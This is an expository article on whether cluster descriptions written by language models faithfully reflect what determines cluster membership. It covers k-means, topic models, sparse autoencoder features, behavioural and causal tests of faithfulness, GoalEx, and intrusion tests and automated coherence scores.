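# Whether Language Models Describe Their Own Clusters Faithfully

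## Clusters, descriptions and what faithfulness means

A cluster description is a short text, from a label to a sentence or two, that states what the items in a group have in common. The items may be news articles, customer complaints or individual words in context. Clustering algorithms form the groups but only assign each item a group number, so someone has to look through the groups and name them. Researchers now often give that job to a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The resulting descriptions are fluent and usually sound right, but their accuracy is hard to check because there is no written criterion to compare them against.

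Such groups form a latent partition, which is a division of items that does not come from labels. Either an algorithm computes it from a model's internal representations, or the model makes it itself. An item's assignment records which cluster it belongs to, or how strongly it belongs. A description is faithful to the extent that it states what actually determines the assignments.

### How the groups come about

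Much clustering of text starts from an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers (a vector) that a trained model computes for a text. Training places texts with similar meanings close together, so the distance between two vectors can be used to estimate how similar the texts are in meaning. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that what counts as similar depends on the training. A model trained to put paraphrases close together may not put a question near its correct long answer, because their wording differs so much. Two embedding models can therefore cluster the same texts differently, and a description that is right for one clustering may be wrong for the other. Researchers also cluster activations, or hidden states, which are the vectors that each layer of a language model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text.

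K-means is a standard algorithm for dividing vectors into groups. The user picks the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts from k provisional centres. It assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the items now assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The quantity it tries to make small is the total squared distance between items and their centres,

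Σⱼ Σₓ ‖x − μⱼ‖²,

where μⱼ is the centre of cluster j and the inner sum runs over the vectors x in that cluster. Once the procedure has settled, an item belongs to whichever cluster has the nearest centre. That rule mentions no topic, style or other property that a person could name. It is also relative. If two centres lie at 2 and 10 on a line, an item at 5 goes to the centre at 2; add a third centre at 6 and the item changes cluster, although nothing about the item has changed.

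Topic models let an item belong to several groups at once. In the classic one, from Blei, Ng and Jordan's *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003), each document has a weight for every topic, and each topic has a weight for every word in the vocabulary. The model treats each word of a document as the result of drawing a topic according to the document's weights and then a word according to that topic's weights. The probability of word w in document d is therefore Σₖ θ(d,k) · φ(k,w), where θ(d,k) is the document's weight for topic k and φ(k,w) is that topic's weight for word w. An article on a football club's finances might be 60 per cent a topic where "match" and "goal" have high weights and 40 per cent one where "debt" and "shares" do. A document's assignment is therefore its row of topic weights, and a "member" of a topic is a document with a high weight for it.

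Sparse autoencoder features are a more recent kind of group. Researchers train an auxiliary network, the sparse autoencoder, on a language model's activations at one location. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder D tries to rebuild h from z. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, give the standard training objective as the average of

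‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the other term penalises many or large entries in z, and λ sets the balance. Each position in z is a feature, with its own direction in the space of activations. A feature is either inactive or active to some degree on a given input, so it divides inputs into those that activate it and those that do not. The objective does not require the inputs that activate a feature to share anything a person could name. Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a person or a model names the feature afterwards, by looking at the inputs on which it is most active and noting what they share.

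### Three senses in which a clustering is a model's own

Researchers sometimes speak of a model's "own" clusters or concepts, which can mean any of three arrangements. These differ in who does the grouping and who describes the groups.

An algorithm may group the model's internal representations, and people or another model then name the groups. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, passed news sentences through BERT, an early language model, and sorted the vectors for about 210,000 tokens into 1,000 clusters per layer. Three human annotators then labelled 279 of the last layer's clusters. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, as it solved mathematics problems. They trained an encoder to compress its hidden states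 into 128 numbers, used k-means to sort the results into 64 clusters, and merged these into 12 coarser groups. The groups track phases such as restating the problem, manipulating symbols and checking candidate values. They are GPT-OSS-20B's own only in the sense that they were made from its vectors. A different model, GPT-5.4, wrote a short name and a one-sentence description for each cluster and group. It worked from exemplars (the members that a describer gets to see), which were typical stretches of text, and not from the vectors that k-means had grouped.

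A model can also sort the items itself when asked. In *Text Clustering as Classification with LLMs* (2024), a language model receives small batches of texts and a few example label names, proposes its own labels, merges similar ones, and then assigns a label to each text. *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023) lets the user state a goal, such as grouping comments on an automatic summariser by what the commenters found wrong. A language model proposes explanations, each describing one possible cluster. A classification step checks every comment against every explanation, and an optimisation step selects clusters that cover most comments with little overlap. Here the model writes each description before the group exists, so the descriptions help to produce the assignments. A model may instead sort items by following the pattern in some labelled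 examples, and be asked only afterwards what rule it followed. Its answer is then a claim about something it has already done, and may be wrong.

The model may also have to describe one of its internal features directly. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) take the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature in Llama-3.1-8B and insert it into a copy of the same model, where a word's embedding would normally go. They then ask the copy which inputs activate the feature. If the feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". The copy answers without seeing those inputs. It needs extra training to do this well, and the example answers it trains on are existing feature descriptions from a public collection, so its vocabulary for its own features comes from outside. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) lists related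 methods, including "Activation Oracles", models trained to answer questions about activation vectors.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and coherence

The most important distinction here is between plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws it for explanations of model predictions in general. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. For clusters, it helps to add coherence, which is how readily people recognise a common theme in the members. Coherence is a property of the cluster rather than its description, so a highly coherent cluster can still have a wrong description.

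Suppose a cluster from a newspaper archive is labelled "sports" and contains only short reports of match results. The cluster is coherent because any reader can see its theme. The label is plausible and true of every member, but it describes the grouping poorly because the archive's interviews with athletes, transfer news and long essays on cycling are in other clusters. Someone who used the label to predict where a new profile of a tennis player belongs would get it wrong. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes a similar point about explanations of single predictions, which can be plausible and objectively correct yet unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way.

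This mistake is easy to make with real clusters because their members tend to share several properties. Dalvi and colleagues give the example of a group of German footballers' first names, all of which appear at the start of a sentence. "Footballers", "German names", "first names" and "words that open a sentence" are all true of the group, and their annotation scheme records all of them. A one-line label would have to leave some out. The annotators judged 243 of the 279 clusters, or 87 per cent, to be meaningful. This result shows that most clusters were coherent, in the sense that people could find a relation among the words, but not whether that relation or another one the words share caused the vectors to cluster.

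Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of explanations should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't understand the model's real process, so they can't compare the two and end up rating plausibility instead. To show the harm a plausible but unfaithful explanation can do, they give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. Six years later, Barez and colleagues find that interpretability methods are still often presented with evidence that their outputs are understandable and less attention to whether those outputs match the model's mechanism, which rewards persuasion. A person can still help test a description by applying it to items without seeing their assignments, because the test is whether the person's answers match the recorded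 assignments.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation, so it will always depart from what the model does on some inputs, and nearly all explanations would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. The same applies to cluster descriptions, because a k-means cluster is a region in a space that may have thousands of dimensions, and no sentence can describe its border exactly. It makes more sense to ask how often a description is wrong, and on which items.

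### Predicting the assignment and naming its cause

Two standards make this definition testable. A description meets the behavioural standard if it predicts whether unseen items belong to the cluster. To test this, the experimenter holds out some items before anyone writes the description. A reader, who may be a person or a language model, then uses the description to work out which of the held-out items belong to the cluster. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, define a faithful explanation in roughly these terms. Testing on the exemplars themselves would prove little, since a description can fit them by listing their incidental features.

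The reader is scored on precision, the share of the items fitting the description that are in the cluster, and recall, the share of the cluster's items that fit the description. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) score descriptions of single neurons this way in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. If 10 of 100 held-out articles belong to the match-report cluster, a reader with the label "sports" might pick 40 articles, including all 10 members, for a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.25. A reader with "short match reports" might pick 11 and get the same recall with a precision of 0.91. Where there are many clusters, the reader can instead choose among all the descriptions at once. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) reports such a test for 64 clusters of text embeddings, in which a language model picked the right description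 for 56 per cent of unseen texts, compared with 1.6 per cent for guessing. The descriptions clearly carry information about the clusters, but often not enough for the model to identify the right one.

The causal standard is stricter. It requires that the property named in the description produce the assignment. Changing only that property in an item should change the item's assignment.

A description can meet the behavioural standard perfectly and fail this one. Suppose the label is now "short match reports" and the reader places every held-out article correctly. Suppose also that every short match report in the archive contains a scoreline such as "2–1", and that no other article does. Then "is a short match report" and "contains a scoreline" pick out the same articles and must get the same score, however many articles from the archive are tested. Yet the embedding model may be responding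 to the scoreline alone. To find out, one has to create articles that the archive lacks, such as a match report with its score deleted or a weather bulletin with a score added, and check which cluster each one is assigned to.

Šekrst and Geld recall a real case of this kind, in which an image classifier recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. The description "pictures of horses" would have predicted its output well on further pictures from that collection but would have been wrong about the cause. They also repeat a warning from OpenAI researchers who automated the labelling of neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. Testing how well a label predicts a neuron's activity does not show whether the label describes what the neuron does or only something correlated with it, and a label based on a correlate may fail when the data change.

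More varied test items narrow the gap but don't close it. Sherburn and colleagues alter their inputs to catch models that follow a slightly different rule, but they concede that a model whose answers always fit "contains the word 'lizard'" could be following "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'" (an invented word). They set that possibility aside as unlikely, which seems fair. The scoreline is harder to dismiss, because a trained model might pick up that sort of surface regularity.

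How hard the causal standard is to apply depends on where the grouping came from. K-means assigns each text to the cluster with the nearest centre, so the open question is which property of the text placed its vector there. When a model sorts items by a description it wrote beforehand, an experimenter can change the wording and see how the assignments change. With internal features and neurons, there is the further question of whether the rest of the model uses them, which Huang and colleagues test by overwriting a neuron's value and checking the model's output. A label that predicts well is enough for someone who only wants to find articles in the newspaper archive, but anyone who plans to apply the label to another newspaper, or to edit a model based on it, needs to know the cause.

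## How a cluster description is written and what gets lost

Researchers usually produce cluster descriptions by computing a vector for each item, clustering the vectors, picking exemplars and keywords from each cluster, and asking a language model what these have in common. They usually keep only a short label. Each step discards information, which may include the property that determined cluster membership.

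### From vectors to a short label

Some information is lost before anyone looks at a cluster. Dalvi and colleagues started with about 5 million tokens of news text but clustered only 210,000, because their algorithm needs about 400 GB of memory for 200,000 vectors. They left out words that occur only once, words that occur more than ten times, and function words such as "of". Their clusters therefore can't show how BERT groups the most common words in English.

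The clustering algorithm may leave out more. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) clustered the activations of nine language models from the GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Tulu families. They scaled every vector to length one, compressed it to 50 numbers, and then ran HDBSCAN, an algorithm that forms clusters only where points lie close together and treats the rest as noise. The median share of tokens assigned to a cluster was 45 per cent, falling from about 65 per cent in early layers to 40 per cent in later ones. A full list of descriptions for a late layer would cover fewer than half of its tokens. K-means, by contrast, assigns every item to the cluster with the nearest centre, so a label also gets attached to outliers that fit no cluster well.

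The describer then receives a few exemplars, often the most typical ones. These are the inputs with the highest activation for a sparse autoencoder feature, or the items nearest the centre for a k-means cluster. In the newspaper archive from the previous section, the items nearest the centre of the match-report cluster might all be football reports of about 200 words. The describer could not tell from these whether the cluster also includes chess results, or how long a report can get before it is assigned to another cluster.

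A method that divides activations into overlapping regions shows exactly what is missing. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fit up to 32,000 regions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, each with a centre and its own directions of spread. An activation x belongs to region k to the degree

Rₖ(x) = πₖNₖ(x) / Σᵢ πᵢNᵢ(x),

where Nₖ(x) is the likelihood of x under region k and πₖ is that region's overall weight. To find the theme of a region, they gave GPT-5-mini 25 contexts with a high Nₖ(x). But membership also depends on the denominator, which compares region k with all the others. A context can be very likely under one region and likelier still under its neighbour, and neighbouring regions tend to hold related meanings. The 25 exemplars contain nothing about where one region stops and the next begins. The labelling task did include a "no pattern"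 answer, but neither GPT-5-mini nor the graduate students who checked its labels chose it often. Perhaps nearly all regions are coherent, or perhaps 25 typical contexts nearly always have something in common.

A describer that is shown only a cluster's members can easily name something that often appears with the deciding property instead of the property itself. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, give an example from image models. A neuron responds to cartons, but cats often sit in cartons, so a describer given only the most strongly activating images may label it "cat". To avoid this, they pair each of those images with a similar one that activates the neuron less than average, such as a picture of a cat without a carton. They then give both sets to a model that accepts images and ask what the first set has that the second lacks.

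They apply the same idea when choosing among candidate labels. Let p be the embedding of an activating image and n that of its contrasting image, both of length one. They replace p with

v = p − γ⟨p, n⟩n,

where ⟨p, n⟩ measures how similar the two are and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to subtract. If p combines "carton" and "cat" while n is mostly "cat", what remains is mostly "carton". The label whose embedding best matches these remainders, summed over many images, wins. There is a cost: if the embeddings of "carton" and "cat" overlap, a high γ also removes part of "carton". Overall, Bouanani and colleagues report that contrasting images made the labels more specific and more faithful. They tested labels partly by generating images from each one and measuring how strongly the neuron responded.

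Some text systems already show the model non-members as well as members when it names a cluster. *Clio* (2024), which describes a system for finding patterns in people's conversations with the language model Claude, has Claude name each cluster from 50 randomly chosen members and the 50 non-members closest to its centre. Claude's instructions are to choose a name that distinguishes the members from the non-members. The random members include some from the edge of the cluster, and the non-members show what lies just outside it. Adding non-members only makes the prompt longer, so there seems to be no good reason to leave them out.

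Finally, the describer has to be brief. Specht and colleagues ask for two to six words. Shafran and colleagues use a prompt that requires one concise description and rules out a list of alternatives. If the exemplars share several properties, as sentence-initial names of German footballers do, the model has to pick one without evidence about which one matters. Readers of the label can't tell that there were other candidates.

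### Naming a model's own clusters

The annotators who labelled BERT's clusters for Dalvi and colleagues had more freedom. They saw each word in its sentences and could give a cluster as many tags as it needed. They produced 174 different tags, 152 of them about meaning. Their agreement on whether a cluster was meaningful was 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Without the sentences the words came from, two of the clusters would both be labeled "decimal numbers", because they contain nothing else. The sentences show that one holds percentages and the other sums of money. These clusters are siblings, meaning that the algorithm split them from a single larger group. The annotators also judged whether siblings would make a meaningful group if recombined, and decided that they would in 142 of 187 cases. So in about three quarters of cases, some sensible description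 fits both siblings, and an annotator who saw only one of them might well have written it.

*ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) turned this procedure into an annotation platform. Annotators see a word cloud with more frequent words shown larger, example sentences and a web search. The platform also suggests labels automatically where a cluster matches a known linguistic category. Dalvi and colleagues count a match when at least 90 per cent of a cluster's tokens fall into the category. Parts of speech matched 30 per cent of BERT's last-layer clusters, and letter case matched 23 per cent. This rule tests precision but not recall, so both clusters of decimals match "cardinal number" even though each leaves out the numbers in the other.

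People annotated 279 clusters from one layer. Specht and colleagues had 9,398 clusters in one Llama model and 11,496 in one Qwen model, so automatic labelling is clearly appealing.

In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) used k-means to sort token activations from models trained on program code into 350 clusters per layer. Computer science students labelled 500 clusters by hand, and GPT-4o did the later labelling. The early prompts listed tokens without the code around them, and GPT-4o called "<" an "Opening Bracket" where the code used it to restrict a type. Sharma and colleagues then added lines of code, worked examples and rules for known problem cases. One rule requires the label "Opening Parenthesis" for "(".

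After these changes, a single expert filling in a questionnaire judged 95.8 per cent of the labels acceptable and 83.2 per cent of the semantic tags better than the human ones. The expert did not have to predict which tokens belong to a cluster, so these figures measure how plausible the labels seemed.

Sharma and colleagues also cut 1,724 raw labels down to 43 standard tags and gave a dictionary of tags to another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, for the final labelling. They report that clusters from three different code models map onto the same small set of concepts, and take this as a sign that the models have converged. But any labeller working from the same short list would probably produce some of that agreement, whatever the clusters contained.

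Specht and colleagues claim less for their labels, which they describe as hypotheses for inspection and keep out of both the clustering and the score that compares models. They gave the language model Mistral Small up to 20 of a cluster's most frequent tokens, four sentences cut off at the token in question, and the ten words the studied model most often predicted next. They included no examples from outside the cluster. Their caution seems right, because the prompt steers the labels. For the last 30 per cent of layers, they instructed Mistral to weight the predicted next words heavily, and they note that this emphasis comes from the prompt, not from a measurement. A cluster in those layers may therefore get a name that fits its predictions even if its members were grouped for another reason. For their separate count of semantic and syntactic clusters, they withheld both the names and the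 layer.

The labels still affect how people read the results. When Specht and colleagues matched clusters between two training stages of the same model, the clusters in one highly ranked pair were named "Name beginnings" and "Equality symbols". They treat this as a poor match, but it could also be a good match with one bad label, and a reader can't tell which from the names alone.

### What makes a description better or worse

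Two studies from 2026 vary the evidence that the describer receives. *LangLasso* (Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues, 2026) uses tables of data instead of texts. A user draws a line around a group of points on a two-dimensional map, and GPT-5-mini explains how the group differs from the rest. The model receives either summary statistics for the group and the rest, a 20 per cent sample of the rows from both, or all the rows. The four datasets cover penguins, bank customers, foods and shoppers.

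The model's descriptions were most reliable when it was given summary statistics rather than a sample of rows or all the rows. In the bank data, 57 per cent of customers without a housing loan took up a deposit, against 36.6 per cent of those with one. The descriptions written from statistics repeatedly included this difference, and those written from samples missed it. For another group of bank customers, the model correctly wrote that all of them had a personal loan when it was given statistics, but wrote that such loans were "very common" when it was given a sample. In two of the four datasets, the full set of rows exceeded the model's input limit. Where the rows fit, the descriptions read more like stories and gave fewer exact values.

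This result slightly overstates the benefit of statistics, because Buchmüller and colleagues checked the descriptions partly against the same statistics they had put in the prompt, and a model can do well on that check by copying. Statistics also didn't help in every case. One group of penguins mixed several species, and the model didn't say so when given any of the three kinds of evidence.

One typical error in the study is inventing a feature. Descriptions of shoppers written from samples occasionally mentioned a stronger response to promotions, which the data did not support. The model may also turn a weak tendency into a firm trend. It is harder to notice when the model omits the deciding feature, because the rest of the description can still be true. In one group of bank customers the average balance was about €781, against €1,612 for everyone else, and the distributions were clearly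 separate. One of the three descriptions written from samples left out the balance and stressed the length of phone calls, which separated the groups less well. Buchmüller and colleagues warn that fluent wording can hide such faults.

The other study, *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), tests how much of the grouping a model needs to be given. The researchers took 100 published reviews that divide a research field into clusters of papers. They reran each review's database search and clustered the papers again, linking two papers if they cite the same earlier work. In a second analysis, they linked papers that cite each other. Language models then wrote the cluster descriptions under six conditions, ranging from seeing only the search query to seeing papers already sorted into clusters.

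To score a set of descriptions, they assigned each paper to the description whose embedding was most similar to the embedding of the paper's title and abstract. They compared these groupings with the actual clusters using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and around 0 for chance agreement. The medians were as follows.

| What the model received | Clusters from shared references | Clusters from direct citations |
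|---|---|---|
| Search query only | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| All papers, unsorted | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| All papers, unsorted, with a first step to select relevant ones | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| All papers, sorted by cluster | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| All papers, sorted by cluster, with a first step to select relevant ones | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Ten most strongly linked papers from each cluster | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Telling the model which papers belong together roughly doubled the score, while showing it the papers without that grouping helped little. In further tests on 20 of the reviews, changing the language model, the prompt or the number of papers changed which of the last three conditions scored highest, but having the clusters still helped in general. Ten central papers worked about as well as the whole cluster, so using only typical papers does not always lower the score much.

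Even the best scores are low. One likely reason is that the clusters came from reference lists and citations, while the model described them from titles and abstracts. Two papers on the same topic can cite different literatures and end up in different clusters, and a description of the topic can't separate them. The scoring method also compares only text, so even a description that named the right literature might not have scored much higher.

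A description can closely resemble an expert's and still be of little help in sorting the papers. Descriptions from all six conditions, including those written from the query alone, scored above 0.8 against the published reviews' descriptions on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Yet the published descriptions themselves scored only 0.05 on the adjusted Rand index. That score is not a fair measure of the experts, because they were describing the clusters in their own data, whereas Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez rebuilt the clusters and matched only their number.

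### When the description comes first

GoalEx, a goal-driven method by Wang and colleagues, starts by giving a language model the user's goal and as many sample texts as fit in three quarters of its input limit. The model suggests about eight descriptions, each of which must be true or false of a single text. This step repeats with other samples until there are about 30 to 50 candidate descriptions.

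A second model, the assigner, then judges whether each candidate description is true of each text, one pair at a time. It is instructed to answer no when uncertain. The answers are recorded in a table, where a(x,j) is 1 if the assigner answers yes for text x and description j, and 0 if it answers no.

In the last step, an optimiser picks K descriptions so that, as far as possible, each text fits exactly one. If s(j) is 1 for a chosen description and 0 for the others, then m(x) = Σⱼ a(x,j)s(j) counts the chosen descriptions that fit text x. The optimiser minimises the sum over all texts of a penalty f(m):

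- f(m) = 1 if m = 0, so that no chosen description fits the text;
- f(m) = 0 if m = 1;
- f(m) = λ(m − 1) if m is greater than 1.

The number λ sets how heavily overlap is penalised and is usually 0.5. Suppose there are ten texts and K is 2. Description A fits six texts, B fits five, two of which A also fits, and C fits three that A does not. A and B together miss one text and overlap on two, for a penalty of 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. A and C also miss one text but don't overlap, for a penalty of 1, so the optimiser selects A and C. Wang and colleagues then propose new candidates for the texts that no description fits, for five rounds in all.

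With this method, a text is in the cluster because the assigner matched it to the description, so there is no hidden rule that the description could misstate. The assigner does the reader's task, except that its outputs become the assignments instead of being checked against them. If the same assigner were tested on held-out texts and gave consistent outputs, it would score perfectly with any description.

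The remaining problem is that the assigner may apply a description differently from how a person would understand it. Wang and colleagues measured this on DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia articles in 14 known categories, by giving the assigner the correct category descriptions. It accepted 99 per cent of the articles on athletes but only 44 per cent of those on companies and 26 per cent of those on artists. Someone who sees a cluster labelled "artists" would not guess that it leaves out about three quarters of the articles on artists. For most categories, the assigner wrongly accepted under 1 per cent of the articles from other categories, but even a low rate can let in many wrong articles when most texts lie outside the cluster. For "natural place", it accepted 41 per cent of the right articles and 3 per cent of all the others. If the 14 categories are equally large, about half of the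 articles it accepted belonged to other categories.

The other weakness is that the descriptions don't cover every text. On 12 realistic collections with eight clusters each, 66 per cent of texts fitted at least one chosen description and 60 per cent fitted exactly one. Wang and colleagues suggest that leaving a text out may be better than forcing it into a cluster where it doesn't belong. That is reasonable if the user is told how much is missing. When people saw a text with two descriptions, one of its own cluster and one of another, they picked the right one 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For k-means clusters of embeddings the figure was 71 per cent, but those clusters were described with lists of keywords instead of sentences, which may explain part of the difference.

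GoalEx does not explain a grouping that already exists. Its clusters depend on the user's goal, so the same texts fall into different groups when the goal changes from topic to language. They also depend on what the proposing model suggests. On DBpedia it proposed "biology", which merged most of the plants with the animals and left the animal category without a good match. That is a sensible way to organise an encyclopedia, but it misdescribes the existing categories. The same would happen with k-means clusters of a model's activations, because none of GoalEx's three steps uses them. A GoalEx description that overlaps heavily with such a cluster is a useful guess about it, but still needs testing against the cluster's own assignments.

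## Intrusion tests and what they leave untested

An intrusion test adds something foreign to a group and asks people to find it. If the real members clearly belong together, the addition should stand out. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced two such tests for topic models, and other researchers have adapted them to document clusters and sparse autoencoder features. In most versions the participants never see a description of the group, so their answers show how coherent the group is but not whether a description of it is accurate.

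### Word intrusion and topic intrusion

Before these tests, researchers mostly judged topic models by held-out likelihood. They fitted a model to part of a collection and measured how much probability it gave to the words in the remaining documents. This shows how well the model predicts new text, but a model might predict well even if its topics make no sense to people.

For word intrusion, Chang and colleagues picked a topic at random, took its five most probable words and added an intruder. The intruder had a low probability in that topic, so it was unlikely to fit the theme by accident, and a high probability in some other topic, so people couldn't spot it just because it was rare. Participants saw the six words in random order and chose the one that did not belong. Most people readily pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess when shown "car, teacher,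 platypus, agile, blue, Zaire".

The score for a topic is its model precision, the share of participants who find the intruder:

MP = (1/S) Σₛ 1(iₛ = ω),

where S is the number of participants, iₛ is the word that participant s chose, ω is the true intruder, and 1(…) equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

One topic from the *New York Times* had the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". If the intruder were "kitchen", taken from a topic about houses, a participant would see something like "proposal, taxis, committee, kitchen, republican, legislation", in which two words look out of place. In the actual study, seven of the eight participants chose "taxis", which the model itself had put in the topic. At most one participant found the real intruder, so the model precision was at most 1/8, or 0.125, which is lower than the 1/6, or about 0.17, expected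 from guessing. The low score correctly shows that the topic contains a word that doesn't fit. But the score would be the same whether the topic was labelled "legislation", "transport" or "cookery", because the test doesn't use the label.

Topic intrusion concerns the assignments. Participants read a document's title and first few sentences, and see four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. Three are the topics with the highest weights for that document, and the intruder is a random choice from the topics with low weights. The score for document d is the topic log odds,

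TLO = (1/S) Σₛ [log θ(d, j*) − log θ(d, jₛ)],

where θ(d, j) is the document's weight for topic j, j* is the true intruder and jₛ is the topic that participant s chose. A correct choice adds 0. A wrong choice adds a negative number, which is larger the more weight the model gave to the topic that the participant rejected. If the intruder has a weight of 0.01 and two of eight participants instead reject a topic with a weight of 0.20, each of them adds log(0.01/0.20), or about −3, and the score is −6/8 = −0.75. The Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored close to 0. The article "Book" touches on history, science and commerce, and had one of the lowest scores.

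Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the older probabilistic latent semantic indexing, and the correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur in the same documents. The correlated topic model usually predicted the held-out documents best but did worst on both human tasks. Across all the models, higher likelihood tended to go with lower model precision.

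This result contradicted the assumption that a better statistical fit brings more meaningful topics, though it may be partly an effect of the test. Chang and colleagues point out that the correlated topic model finds related topics, so an intruder may come from a topic closely related to the one being tested. People would then miss the intruder even if the tested topic made sense.

The instructions also limit what the test can detect. Chang and colleagues told participants to attend to the meanings of words and ignore grammar and spelling. That suits topics in news articles, but clusters of a language model's vectors can also reflect the form of words, and some of BERT's clusters reflect letter case. Someone following these instructions would see a cluster of capitalised words with nothing else in common as a random list, even though "capitalised words" describes it exactly.

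### Scores that replace the participants

Asking people is slow and costs money, so developers of topic models turned to scores that a computer can calculate from word counts. The usual one is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words wᵢ and wⱼ it is

NPMI(wᵢ, wⱼ) = log[P(wᵢ, wⱼ) / (P(wᵢ)P(wⱼ))] / (−log P(wᵢ, wⱼ)),

where P(wᵢ) is the share of short stretches of text that contain wᵢ, and P(wᵢ, wⱼ) is the share that contain both words. The stretches are often ten words long and come from a large reference collection such as Wikipedia. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

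Suppose two words each occur in 1 per cent of the stretches. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.01 per cent, and their NPMI would be 0. If they occur together in 0.5 per cent, the numerator is log 50, or 3.9, and the denominator is −log 0.005, or 5.3. The NPMI is then 0.74. The maximum is 1, which two words reach if they only occur together.

Earlier studies found that NPMI agreed reasonably well with people's judgements of older topic models. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), Hoyle, Goel and colleagues asked whether this still held for neural topic models, which use neural networks to fit the topics. They reviewed 40 papers that claimed more coherent topics for such models, and none included a systematic human evaluation.

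They then ran one themselves. They trained LDA and two neural models on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, with 50 topics each, and had at least 15 people judge every topic they tested. By NPMI, a neural model called D-VAE was clearly the best on both collections. People saw smaller differences between the models. D-VAE did best on word intrusion, but LDA did better when people rated topics on a three-point scale.

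Hoyle and colleagues tested how often automated scores are misleading by repeatedly drawing two random sets of 50 topics and treating them as the output of two competing models. They checked whether the sets differed significantly in NPMI and whether they differed in human scores. Depending on the task and the texts, 31 to 48 per cent of the significant NPMI differences did not appear in the human scores. Even with the best automated score they tried, such false differences occurred about a fifth of the time. A researcher who picks a model by NPMI alone therefore runs a considerable risk of basing the choice on a difference that no user would notice.

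One reason is that NPMI favours rare words that nearly always appear together. D-VAE produced a topic with "spore", "basidia", "spores", "mycologist" and "hyphae", which had a higher NPMI than any LDA topic from the same collection. Participants said they knew the words in over 90 per cent of cases for LDA but only 70 per cent for D-VAE. The opposite error also occurs, as with a topic about New York's city government that had an NPMI of only 0.09 even though every participant found the intruder.

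Hoyle and colleagues also found cases where word intrusion itself seems to fail. One LDA topic contained "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "market", "listed" and "broker", which have no obvious common meaning but are typical of the newspaper's property listings. Another topic, with "condolences", "mourn", "board_of_directors" and "esteemed", came from obituaries. Only 23 per cent of participants found the intruder in each topic, barely above chance. Yet "property listings" and "obituaries" are probably accurate descriptions, and anyone who saw the articles could have written them. The two human tasks also gave conflicting results for the obituary topic, since people gave the same words an average rating of 2.6 out of 3.

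Automated and human measures can disagree even more in a specialised field. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, fitted six kinds of topic model to 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. Philosophy students with training in the field looked for one intruder among five words, so guessing would find 20 per cent of intruders. The automated score was C_V, a relative of NPMI that uses longer stretches of text. Top2Vec had the highest C_V, between 0.72 and 0.80, but the students found only 69 per cent of its intruders, the lowest share for any model. BERTopic had the second-lowest C_V, between 0.52 and 0.62, but the students found 90 per cent of its intruders, the highest share.

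Only five students did the intrusion task, and the uncertainty for individual models is large, so the exact order of the middle models means little. The reversal between Top2Vec and BERTopic is harder to dismiss. Prouteau and colleagues suggest that the students used general knowledge, whereas C_V measures only how often words occur together in the philosophy articles.

They also checked whether the choice of intruder affected the results. In this collection, people did slightly worse when the intruder's embedding was more similar to those of the topic's words, but the correlation was weak (−0.145), and correcting for it did not change the ranking of the models. In a separate task, the students decided whether eight words came from one topic or from two similar ones. Top2Vec did best, so a model can have topics that are easy to tell apart and still do poorly on intrusion.

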